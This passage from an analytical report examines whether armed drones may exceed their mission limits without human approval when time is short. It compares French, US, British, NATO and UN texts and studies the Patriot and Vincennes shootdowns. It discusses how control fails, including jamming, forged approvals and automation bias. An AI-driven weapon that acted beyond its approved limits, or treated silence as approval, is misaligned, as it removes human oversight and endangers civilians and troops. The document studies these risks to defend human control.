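At 40 s each, the five checks would take one person all 200 s. But the staff can look up the last two answers before take-off and attach them to the framework, along with the reason for drawing the box where it is. This leaves three checks, which take 120 s, without anyone approving an attack in advance.

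The officer's answer also has to be genuine. The committee warns that attackers could take control of a weapon or alter its targeting, and a forged approval would be an easy way to do so. Paragraph 133 therefore suggests confirming orders by two different means. Requiring both makes an order less likely to get through. If each of two independent links works 90% of the time, both work 81% of the time and at least one works 99% of the time. A sensible rule would require both links for an approval that widens the framework but accept a cancellation over either, because a forged approval may kill people, while a forged cancellation wastes a mission.

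After the strike, G5 requires the command to evaluate the consequences, and G14 requires feedback to reach other operational units and the technical and legal authorities. Under G18, engineers should qualify a weapon in a way that makes it possible to investigate an incident. The record should include requests that did not lead to a strike, because a record of strikes alone would not show that the procedure is failing if, for example, officers missed the deadline on six of the last ten alerts.

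### What the drone should do if nobody answers

If 03:03:30 passes without an answer, the drone could abort the mission and go home, continue hunting radars under the old framework, or attack the launcher anyway. It first has to determine whether its message reached headquarters. An automatic receipt from headquarters lets the software distinguish a lost message, which it should resend by another route, from one that an officer has received and is still considering.

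Aborting is the most cautious choice for the area around the launcher, but it abandons the mission. If other aircraft are relying on the drone to destroy a radar before 04:00, their crews will be in more danger. Aborting also gives the enemy an easy defence, because one jammer could send every drone in range home.

If the drone continues its old mission, it leaves the troops exposed to the launcher but can still destroy the radars. Jamming then gains the enemy much less, because it prevents changes to the mission without stopping it.

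Attacking by default would save the troops if the drone is right about the launcher. But jamming the link would then let the drone attack targets nobody had approved, when nobody could stop it. An enemy could exploit this by jamming the link and parking a dummy launcher next to a hospital. Even with a working link, if an officer doubted the picture and took another minute to look at it, the delay would count as approval. Software with this default would also violate G7 and G6.

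French texts support more than one of the cautious defaults. Paragraph 133 mentions self-destruction and *rappel à la base*, a recall, which works only if the drone can receive it. The English version has "return to base", which sounds automatic. The French joint doctrine centre limits "semi-autonomous" systems to their last framework, but allows for an automatic return to base when a remotely operated aircraft loses contact.

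The list in paragraph 133 is only a set of examples, which also includes constant communication and tracking the weapon's position. Most of these measures stop or track a weapon, and only constant communication and the double-checked order help an officer approve something new. G17 requires mechanisms that keep people in control, including emergency deactivation "if necessary". The committee considers such a device very important, but only one of several solutions, to be chosen on solid grounds. For example, switching off a drone above friendly troops could drop its warhead on them.

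The best default is for the drone to continue the old mission for a limited time. The longer the silence lasts, the less reliable the old framework becomes, because friendly troops may have moved into the box since the last message. A commander could let the drone hunt for another 30 minutes without contact and then require it to return. Under a broadly similar US policy, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as intended should end it or seek further input from its operator.

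These steps don't help a ship that has 14 s to stop a missile, because no officer can receive an alert, assess the situation and validate a new framework in that time. The framework therefore has to cover such attacks before the crew switches the system on.

### Changes that need more than an officer's approval

Changes to the *domaine d'emploi*, the field of employment, should not go through this procedure even if everyone answers promptly. They fall under the regulated process in G18. G7 concerns the *cadre d'emploi*, the framework for one mission, which is easy to confuse with the *domaine d'emploi*.

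Even if an officer can see the launcher in the picture, nobody knows whether a drone tested only on radars will steer into it or into the lorry beside it. Checking this takes trials with many images, and no officer, whatever their authority, can run those in four minutes.

The French Ministry of Armed Forces' committee took a stricter position in its January 2025 *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies by the French Armed Forces*. Principle 7 requires the forces to clearly define each system's uses and to test, verify and approve the system for them. They must also review these checks as the system and its uses change. An officer who sent an untested drone after the launcher could comply with G7 and still violate Principle 7.

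Some changes also need legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. France conducts this review during a weapon's preparation, production and operational use. According to paragraph 128, a weapon already in service needs another review when an innovation in the weapon or in doctrine changes its functions enough to cast doubt on the previous legal opinion.

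Moving the box by 3 km would hardly do that, but new software that recognises launchers probably would. In 2025 the committee called for a full legal review whenever the forces develop or integrate AI in a system, particularly to identify, classify or open fire.

Many small approvals can add up to the same change. Suppose officers validate an attack on a launcher every night for a month. Each approval looks like a change of mission, but by the end the unit is using a radar-hunting drone mainly against launchers, and no lawyer has considered it in that role. Paragraph 128 arguably requires a review at that point, but somebody has to notice that the weapon's function has changed. The staff could count validations by type and refer the matter to the technical and legal authorities after the third of the same kind.

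These processes will be under pressure to move faster. In Ukraine, a new technology now lasts six weeks on average before the enemy counters it, according to a French Senate report by Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc (2026), *Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l’usage de l’intelligence artificielle*. By the end of a six-month review, the enemy could have adapted four times. This is a good reason to keep testers and lawyers ready to review an update in days, but not to have the officer on duty do their work instead.

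### How commanders request new rules of engagement

Armed forces already have a procedure for changing limits during an operation. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), written for use by any country, provides formats for three messages: a commander's request for a rule, a higher authority's authorisation, and an implementation message that puts the rule into effect.

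The drone's alert corresponds to the request, and the officer's validation to the authorisation. The drone has no separate implementation step, because it acts as soon as it has loaded the new limits. Keeping authorisation and implementation separate lets a human commander obtain an authority and hold it in reserve until it is needed. An officer could separate the two steps for the drone by approving the new limits at 03:01 but withholding the final signal until the last check was complete.

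The handbook also separates rules of engagement from operation orders, which assign missions and give tactical instructions. The French framework in G6 includes both a target and the rules of engagement, so a new framework may need approval from two people. If the launcher is too close to a neutral border, for instance, the unit's commander can assign the target but cannot relax the border rule. The alert should therefore identify which limits each officer has to change. Otherwise the first officer to reply may approve a change that only someone else has the authority to make.

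Outsiders can rarely find out how long such requests take. Almost all the handbook's reviewers believed that real rules of engagement have to be secret. The basic documents change slowly. The standing US rules of June 2005 were still current in 2020, according to *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a handbook for US military lawyers. Quicker changes therefore have to come from measures for particular operations.

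Soldiers can tolerate a slow procedure because self-defence covers many of their most urgent cases. Cole and colleagues hold that soldiers may use force against an actual or imminent attack in every situation, including armed conflict. Their handbook also has rules on protecting others, though national laws differ on how much force they allow for this. In many armies, a soldier who saw the launcher's crew about to fire on comrades would not have to send a request and wait.

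G7 has no equivalent exception, since it applies however urgent the situation is. An army that copied the request procedure for its drones would get the delay without the exception that makes it acceptable. But the committee had good reason to leave the exception out. In a war, almost any enemy weapon is about to threaten someone, so a drone allowed to attack in defence of others would rarely need to request validation. The better remedy is to give the power to validate to an officer who can answer within the four minutes and take the danger to the troops into account.

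### The 2025 opinion and French practice since

The committee's 2025 opinion could seem to have weakened G7. Under Principle 9, people should make decisions at the appropriate level and at the right time, and must report them to the higher authority. Reporting a decision is much easier than getting it approved. The French text on Vie publique requires the decision to be *accompagnée d'un compte rendu* (accompanied by a report), but does not require the report to arrive before anyone acts.

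But Principle 9 concerns an officer's duty to a superior, while G7 requires people to validate a machine's actions. A captain near the threatened troops could satisfy both by validating the attack on the launcher and then reporting it to a colonel. A drone that attacked first and reported afterward would violate G7, and Principle 9 could not excuse it, because there would be no human decision to report. Principle 9 therefore does not weaken the requirement for validation. It also fills a gap in G7 by suggesting that the captain's approval can be enough if the orders give the captain that authority.

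Other passages strengthen the position of the officer who receives an alert. Under Principle 8, human decisions remain subordinate to the command's assessment of the situation, and under paragraph 55, only people may evaluate risks and decide to accept them. Officers may also disagree with the software's conclusion. The committee considers intuitive doubts legitimate and wants commanders to check them whenever possible. An officer can therefore refuse the drone's request because the picture looks wrong, without proving that it is wrong. If there is no time to check, G7 applies, and an officer who still has doubts at 03:03:30 does not approve the request.

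The 2025 opinion could loosen control in practice through Guideline 6, on letting officers adjust the level of automation. Paragraph 58 adds that forces must be able to automate some tasks in time-sensitive situations, such as mass attacks, an enemy's use of automated systems or, more broadly, high-intensity combat, which could cover most of a major war.

A commander who expected such combat could let the drone attack any launcher within 20 km all night. The launcher at 03:00 would then be inside the framework, so there would be no alert and nothing to validate. The 2025 opinion follows on from the 2021 one and does not withdraw G7, but commanders can reduce how often G7 applies by writing broader frameworks.

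The July 2026 Senate report goes further in this direction. In their summary, Le Gleut and colleagues say that the operator of a PALWS can be "on the loop" by defining in advance the conditions under which it acts. The phrase usually means that a person can still cancel an attack. Their example of an existing PALWS is a fire-and-forget missile, which nobody can redirect after launch. Such a missile could not receive a new framework, and the command could not cancel its mission as G5 envisages. If it counts as a PALWS, the human role can end at launch and G7 has no practical effect.

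The senators want doctrine updated and argue that human control must not impose constraints incompatible with operational realities. They point to parts of the Ukrainian front where jamming blocks nearly all radio communication, so a procedure that depends on a reply cannot work there. They also argue that lethality loses its meaning when autonomous systems fight each other. Both arguments are persuasive for interceptors that shoot down drones, and the senators call for more autonomy only for defense. Neither argument justifies letting a drone choose to attack a crewed launcher, because the attack could kill people and the launcher may be out of the jammers' range.

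In a report for the Assemblée nationale, deputies accept that AI is already speeding up military decisions, but argue that the issue is whether people may transfer this kind of decision to a machine at all, not just how autonomous a weapon is. On that view, France could speed up validation but could not skip it.

EGE's *Robotisation du champ de bataille*, a report by master's students, takes a third position. The students reject the idea that a human must always validate the shot, because many people and systems contribute to a strike. They prefer to judge the quality of control over the whole process. The report carries little authority, but the objection is reasonable. It does not contradict G7, which lets the machine fire as long as people have approved the limits. The students also want human control at all three stages (development, activation and operation), so a broad framework at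 launch would not make up for a lack of control later.

A French officer would have to look for a binding version of G7 in the employment doctrine for a particular weapon. By 2027, the French forces plan to test Pendragon, their first robotic combat unit, in which aerial drones and ground robots will work together. Before the unit can follow G7, someone will have to specify in writing who answers an alert, how quickly, and what the robots do if no answer comes.

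## How states' policies make exceptions for urgency

In the United States, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires enough testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that an autonomous weapon will complete each engagement within a time frame, area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

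If the drone is diving at a radar mounted on a lorry and the lorry drives out of the box, the directive requires the drone to break off or ask its operator, and to break off if nobody answers. This rule has no exception for urgency. It also applies to attacking the launcher, since that would take the drone outside its limits too.

The US directive is still looser than the French guidelines. Under guideline G6, a weapon must not even be able to leave its framework unaided, whereas the US rule is a standard for design and testing that engineers can meet with a weapon they expect to obey almost always. The directive defines "failure" broadly enough to include jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, rather than getting the risk as low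 as possible by never attacking.

An attack on the launcher might not count as an unintended engagement. The directive defines this as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets of US military operations. In the example, the rules of engagement allow attacks on launchers, so a lawyer could argue that commanders did intend launchers to be targets, just not for this drone. The stop-or-ask rule would still forbid the attack, but a test that counted only unintended engagements would miss it.

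The directive leaves some cases unclear. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article on the US law and policy site Just Security, describes a case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a particular formation of enemy tanks that it spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The directive treats a particular formation as a target that the operator has selected, but not a general class such as "tanks". It doesn't specify whether the swarm may hunt for the individual tanks. If the communications link works, the operator can resolve the doubt. If it doesn't, the cautious reading is that the swarm should stop, because it can no longer tell which tanks the brigade chose.

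The US text seems stricter than the French one on machine learning. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that a system must go through testing again if machine learning changes its operating state. Such retesting is hardly possible while a drone is in flight. The French committee's G9 leaves open the conditions for learning during a mission.

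### Approval to field a weapon and approval to fire

Most of the directive's exceptions for urgency concern whether the US forces may have an autonomous weapon, rather than whether to use it in a given situation. Three senior officials have to approve a new autonomous weapon before the forces formally develop it, and three have to approve it again before the forces field it, or put it into operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. Commanders and operators then decide when to use the weapon, and they have to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

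Some urgent situations require a new weapon, while others require permission to use an existing one. A brigade that needs a new interceptor before the enemy's next offensive has weeks or months to get it. A ship with 14 s to stop a missile, or a drone with four minutes to get an answer, already has its weapon and needs permission to use it.

The best-known exception covers defensive weapons. The forces can skip the senior review for a weapon that meets all of these conditions:

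- an operator supervises it and can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage
- it selects and engages only materiel, which means equipment and not people
- it intercepts time-critical attacks, or saturation attacks that overwhelm the defence by numbers
- it defends an installation with people in it, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board

The ship's missile defence and a gun that protects a base against 20 drones at once both fit this description. The exception waives only the senior review. The weapon still needs testing, its design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the stop-or-ask rule still applies. Supervision may have little effect, though. An operator with 14 s to spare may be able to recognise an airliner and stop the system, but one with less than 3 s may only be able to prevent a second shot.

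Commanders must also use such weapons only in their approved role. If a crew wanted its missile defences to fire back automatically at the launch site on shore, the senior officials would have to approve it first, because that would no longer be interception. The exception doesn't cover the drone either, because it is meant to search for targets to attack.

The 2023 version extended the exception in two ways that worried some specialists. One covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". An armed robot dog carrying supplies near enemy tanks could fight them in its own defence, and although a tank is materiel, it usually has people inside. The robot has no crew to protect, so the case for speed is also much weaker than it is for a ship.

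The other extension covers networked defence, where the weapon is not located at the installation it protects. Breaking Defense concluded that if the network fails and no supervisor is on site, the weapon may still fire. That could save lives if an enemy jams the network before a missile attack, but a technical fault could also set the weapon off and kill people. The directive doesn't fully settle the matter, because it defines a supervised weapon as one *designed* to let operators step in, and a weapon can meet that definition while its operator is cut off. An army that cares about supervision would need a separate order on what the weapon does when it loses its connection.

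In cases of "urgent military need", any of four senior officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the directive's senior review. A waiver wouldn't cancel the stop-or-ask rule, which is in a different part of the directive. But the senior officials' review includes checking that a new weapon obeys this rule, so a waiver would leave that check to the engineers' ordinary tests and the legal review.

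Outsiders can't tell how much the waiver matters in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, and by 2023 the department was declining to discuss specific weapons, according to Breaking Defense. A law for the 2026 fiscal year now requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

### The update that was due in September

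The directive may change soon or may have changed already. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review the updated version every year. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, dates the signature to 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September.

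As of early December, no updated text seems to be public. The department may have missed the deadline or issued a new version without publishing it. By law it has to tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, so some legislators may know more than the public. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best available guide to US policy, though it may no longer be current.

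The memorandum gives some idea of what the White House wants from the update, which should ensure that the forces adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of *individuals*, which excludes machines. But it defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A drone could meet that definition if it attacked the launcher without asking anybody, as long as an officer was watching and could call it off. An update based only on this definition would be much weaker than the stop-or-ask rule.

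US doctrine is moving in the same direction. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets, without announcing the change. The document isn't public, but Bloomberg saw it and reported on it in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, published by NDTV. According to the report, the document describes a coming shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. It also says the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

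The French committee is worried about weapons that deviate from doctrine. But if it becomes doctrine for machines to act first, a machine that does so no longer deviates, and only the limits on its particular mission still restrain it.

### What the Senate proposed

Some senators want to put the restraints into law so that the Pentagon could not change them alone. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill with a section on autonomous weapons. According to Liang, it would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an engagement, and have fail-safe mechanisms that let a person take manual control. The weapons would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and the Pentagon would keep a register of failures and near misses. The committee still endorsed autonomous weapons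 and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. Neither version was law when Liang wrote in the summer, and Liang was unsure whether the Senate's language would get through Congress.

The committee mostly followed a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). As introduced, the bill handles urgency less carefully than the directive. Three differences matter here, and the committee may have changed any of them:

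- **Stop or ask.** Reviewers would check that a weapon is designed to complete engagements within its limits *or*, if it isn't designed that way, that it will stop or ask. Read literally, a drone designed to stay in its box wouldn't need a fallback for the night when the design fails. This looks like a drafting slip.
- **Supervised defence.** The directive excuses these weapons only from the senior review. The bill would excuse them from its general requirements as well, including the one for appropriate human judgement, and it drops the condition that they defend people. A separate ban on using lethal force without such judgement would still apply.
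- **Legal review.** In a real conflict, an official could temporarily waive the updated legal review that a weapon needs before fielding.

The bill would also allow weapons that no human continuously monitors, under certain conditions. The defense secretary would have to find the weapon safer and more reliable for its intended use than supervised alternatives, and notify the defense committees, any of which could block it within 30 days. This exception is more defensible than one for urgency because it depends on evidence about the weapon. That standard would be hard to meet for a drone that chooses new targets, because there is no good test data for unforeseen situations.

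### Treating delay as a risk

The Pentagon's newest exception is for defences against drones. On 28 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to get these weapons to units faster. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reports that legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need. If tests point to a low or manageable risk, officials will grant interim or time-limited approval while the longer paperwork continues. Commanders must weigh both the risk of delay and the risk of using the weapon.

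A corrected copy of the guidance, dated 5 November, gives more detail about refusals. Officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the joint task force for countering drones, according to Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

Recording the harm caused by delay is reasonable, because officials are rarely blamed when their caution makes a weapon arrive too late. But an official who refuses a request also has to sign an explanation, which makes approval easier than refusal. If an approver doesn't reply within 30 days, the requester has to notify the secretary's office. An unanswered request therefore goes to a superior and, as under G7, doesn't count as approved.

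The department says the memorandum doesn't change the rules on using these weapons in operations. An operator who receives an interceptor in ten days instead of six months still needs the same authority to fire it. The distinction between receiving a weapon and using it is a little unclear, since Vincent describes the requests as being to *employ* counter-drone weapons. A commander could also easily apply the paperwork's idea of a "risk of inaction" to the decision to shoot.

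A separate policy from December 2025 does deal with use. *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, from the Department of War (the Department of Defense's newer name), gives commanders on the ground discretion to defend the airspace over the department's sites in the United States against drones. This saves time because the nearest commander can decide without asking higher up, but it gives no new authority to a machine.

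### Britain, and allies who share one system

Britain's published policy deals with speed more directly. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence stated that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have human involvement suited to the context. This could mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. The ministry gave the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where the ship's defences may have to fire faster than a person could react. A person has still made a decision in such a case, but before the attack began. The policy offers little help with the launcher, because the preset limits exclude it.

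National policies can conflict when allies connect their weapons. In *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, Oktenli (2026) imagines three NATO members sharing one network of sensors and weapons. One requires a person to authorise every engagement, another lets the machine attack within approved limits, and the third treats the same attack as routine self-defence. NATO has principles for the responsible use of AI, such as accountability and traceability, but they don't determine which member's rules apply. A cautious member may learn afterwards that it took part in a strike its own rules forbid.

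Responsibility is just as unclear. It could lie with the state whose weapon fired, the state whose sensors found the target, or the commander whose network settings fixed the threshold. According to Oktenli, nobody designates one of them in advance. The Australian officer with ninety seconds to approve an ally's recommendation had a lawyer to ask, whereas a shared machine would apply whichever setting somebody had loaded.

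Oktenli wants each state to declare its threshold in a form that software can read. The shared system would then apply the most restrictive threshold and log which one it used, and the allies would practise handling their disagreements in exercises. This would work well for the launcher. If one ally insists on human approval, the drone waits for that approval and the other allies lose some speed.

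Air defence could fail disastrously if one ally requires an operator to approve each interception. A few drones out of a wave of 20 may get through and hit troops whose own government would have let the system fire without approval. The allies would do better to agree on separate thresholds for intercepting drones and for attacking crewed targets.

"Most restrictive" can also be hard to define. Suppose one ally requires human approval for every attack on a launcher but allows attacks near towns, while another lets the machine decide but forbids attacks within 5 km of a town. Neither policy is stricter overall, so the system would have to apply the stricter rule on each point, attacking only with human approval and only more than 5 km from a town. A monitor can combine limits on distances and hours this way, but not standards such as excessive harm to civilians.

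Oktenli doubts that the chain of command can solve the problem, because machines act too fast for the commander to make a deliberate decision. That is true during the attack, but a coalition commander can set the thresholds before anyone switches the system on, much as air-defence commanders use a weapons control status to tell crews how freely they may fire.

### The UN text on changing a mission

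The clause closest to the French G7 comes from UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The talks use "lethal autonomous weapon system" (LAWS) in a broad sense that includes the drone. *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft negotiated by the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS, says states should ensure that a system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention.

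The clause has no exception for urgency, but the word "significantly" makes it unclear which changes the clause covers. Moving the box by 3 km to attack a new kind of target is surely significant. An attack 50 m outside the box might not be, although G7 would require validation for it. Some participants at a January 2026 meeting were concerned about this word, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners. "Human intervention" is also vague, because it could mean approving the change or only having set the rule the machine follows to make it.

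By late summer, paragraph 36 of the draft included assurances that only a human can change the target and mission parameters, according to the paraphrase in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement of 1 September. This is closer to G7, though the paraphrase may omit a qualifying word. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) pressed states to keep all of the paragraph's practical measures.

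Hours before the experts adopted their final report on 4 September, Turkey put its interpretation of paragraph 36(d) on record. According to a UN transcript, Turkey said the paragraph doesn't rule out autonomous functions, including for self-protection and navigation, within parameters that a human authorised beforehand. This suggests that the paragraph still contained a clause about mission parameters. Turkey's interpretation doesn't bind other states. It is fairly modest, because a machine that acts within authorised parameters hasn't changed them, but it doesn't limit how wide the parameters may be.

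None of this is binding yet. The convention's review conference extended the talks in November and left the experts to recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that the way to a binding text was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and the convention works by consensus. A state that let its drones change their own mission parameters would therefore break no UN rule on those parameters, though the law of war would still apply to every attack.

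### Whether the duty to ask lapses, shrinks or moves earlier

| Text | What happens when time is short |
|---|---|
| French guideline G7 (2021) | The duty to ask stays, however urgent the situation |
| US directive, weapon at its limits (2023) | The duty stays: stop or ask |
| US directive, supervised defence | The human decision moves earlier, to switching the system on; the senior review lapses |
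| US directive, waiver | The senior review can lapse; the rule for combat stays |
| US counter-drone memorandum (2026) | The reviews before fielding shrink; the rules on use stay |
| British policy (2022) | The decision can move earlier, to setting the limits |
| UN draft (December 2025) | The duty stays for "significant" changes; it was never meant to be binding by itself |

None of these texts lets a weapon exceed its limits without asking permission, even when time is short. Under all of them, the drone should not attack the launcher unless someone approves, though the UN draft is only a recommendation and the British policy only implies this. The exceptions for urgency mostly waive or reduce the work that officials and lawyers do before a weapon enters service.

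When an attack leaves only seconds to respond, people decide in advance whether to use force. This is reasonable for missile defence, because the crew knows what kind of object will arrive and from roughly which direction, and can anticipate the likely mistakes before switching the system on. It is less convincing for a weapon that searches for targets over a wide area, because an officer who approves an attack at noon knows little about who will be standing beside a targeted launcher at three in the morning.

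As with G7, commanders can also avoid the duty to ask by setting wider limits on what a system may do by itself. The December UN draft goes furthest to prevent this. It calls for states to restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a system may undertake by itself, but gives no figure for any of them.

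## Whether a human check works under time pressure

Every policy that requires a machine to get approval before it changes its mission relies on the person who decides. In the launcher example, an officer has 200 seconds from the drone's alert to decide whether to approve the attack. The delay is worthwhile only if the officer approves good proposals and rejects bad ones.

Suppose a headquarters receives 100 such requests in a month, and 18 of them are mistakes. An officer who approves everything lets all 18 through, so the check only adds delay. An officer who refuses half the requests at random stops, on average, nine mistakes but also 41 sound attacks. The check is useful if the officer stops, for example, 14 of the mistakes and refuses only four of the 82 sound requests.

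To check a drone's target identification well, an officer needs information that the drone doesn't have. A label reading "rocket launcher, 94%" gives the officer no reason to disagree with the software. But an officer who knows that friendly engineers parked a bridge-laying lorry at those coordinates an hour ago can see that the drone has mistaken the lorry for a launcher.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

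Patriot is a US Army air-defence system with two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Its role in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to shoot down ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, it had no general role against aircraft, but crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

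On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an electronic challenge, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but it received no answer. The crew fired, killing both airmen.

The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the British board of inquiry, whose findings appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). Much had gone wrong before that minute began:

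- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq might have. A descending Tornado fitted them.
- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the airmen didn't know.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted challenge that all coalition aircraft used.
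- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
- The planners who set the routes home had not taken the Patriot batteries' positions into account.

The board uses "autonomous" to mean that the battery's crew was working apart from other units, not that the software chose the target.

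Before firing, the crew challenged the aircraft's transponder and got no reply. But the software already used a missing reply as one of its signs of a missile, so the check gave the crew little new information. Contacting headquarters would have been a better check, because other units might have recognised the Tornado as friendly. Waiting might also have helped, because the board thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. However, a crew that waits while a real missile approaches may be killed.

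Commanders responded by having batteries keep their launchers on standby, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". This added human step was supposed to give people a second look.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so this amounted to an order to fire. Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The officer either did not know what the order would do or forgot in the rush.

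According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. Their agreement is weak confirmation, because the command centre acted on the batteries' reports, as NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* makes clear, and the two batteries used the same kind of radar. As in Ramos's firefight, the three sources may have shared one mistake.

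An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the interceptors in flight. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air-defence systems, considers this unfair and says that both crews did what the Army had trained them to do. However, NBC News's account of the official findings includes the heading "Procedures violated", so it is less clear in the F/A-18 case than in the Tornado case that people followed the rules.

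### Why the crews trusted the system

Patriot did its main job well. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused any damage. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft (Hawley 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*).

Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. These errors still made up almost a fifth of the engagements, because there were few enemy missiles to engage. A crew that understood this would have been more suspicious of an alarm, especially in an area where friendly aircraft were returning to base.

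According to Hawley, the Army's Patriot culture instead taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but training did not include this information. Investigators criticised the training for relying on "rote drills", and commanders often put inexperienced people in key positions. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) adds that controllers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had weakened.

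Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily *automation bias*. Hawley traces it to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders made years before the war. The general who commissioned Hawley's research described the operator's working day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley had argued against using Patriot in automatic mode since the early 1990s, so he had reason to see the shootdowns as proof that he was right. But the Defense Science Board, whose task force included engineers and retired generals, also concluded that operators needed more control. The Board recognised that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic system, but in Iraq friendly aircraft flew over 4,000 sorties for each enemy missile.

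### How the Vincennes crew misread correct data

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai with about 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compares what the crew remembered with recordings from the ship's Aegis system.

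The ship was already in a gunfight with Iranian small boats. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the American holiday weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that military and civilian aircraft shared.

| Time (UTC) | What the sensors showed | What people thought or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | An aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas, 47 nautical miles away and at 900 ft | The ship starts to track it |
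| 06:50 | A military identification signal appears once, possibly from another aircraft on the ground | Word spreads on board that the aircraft is an F-14 |
| 06:51 | The aircraft is 28 nautical miles away | The ship reports an approaching F-14 and asks permission to fire at 20 nautical miles. Headquarters agrees but tells the ship to warn the aircraft first |
| 06:52 | It reaches 20 nautical miles and climbs through 10,000 ft | The captain holds fire |
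| 06:53:45 | It is about 15 nautical miles away and still climbing | At about this time, a petty officer starts to report that it is descending |
| 06:54:05 | It is above 13,000 ft and still climbing | The captain turns the firing key |

The missiles hit the airliner 38 seconds later. It was inside its assigned air corridor and had climbed continuously since take-off.

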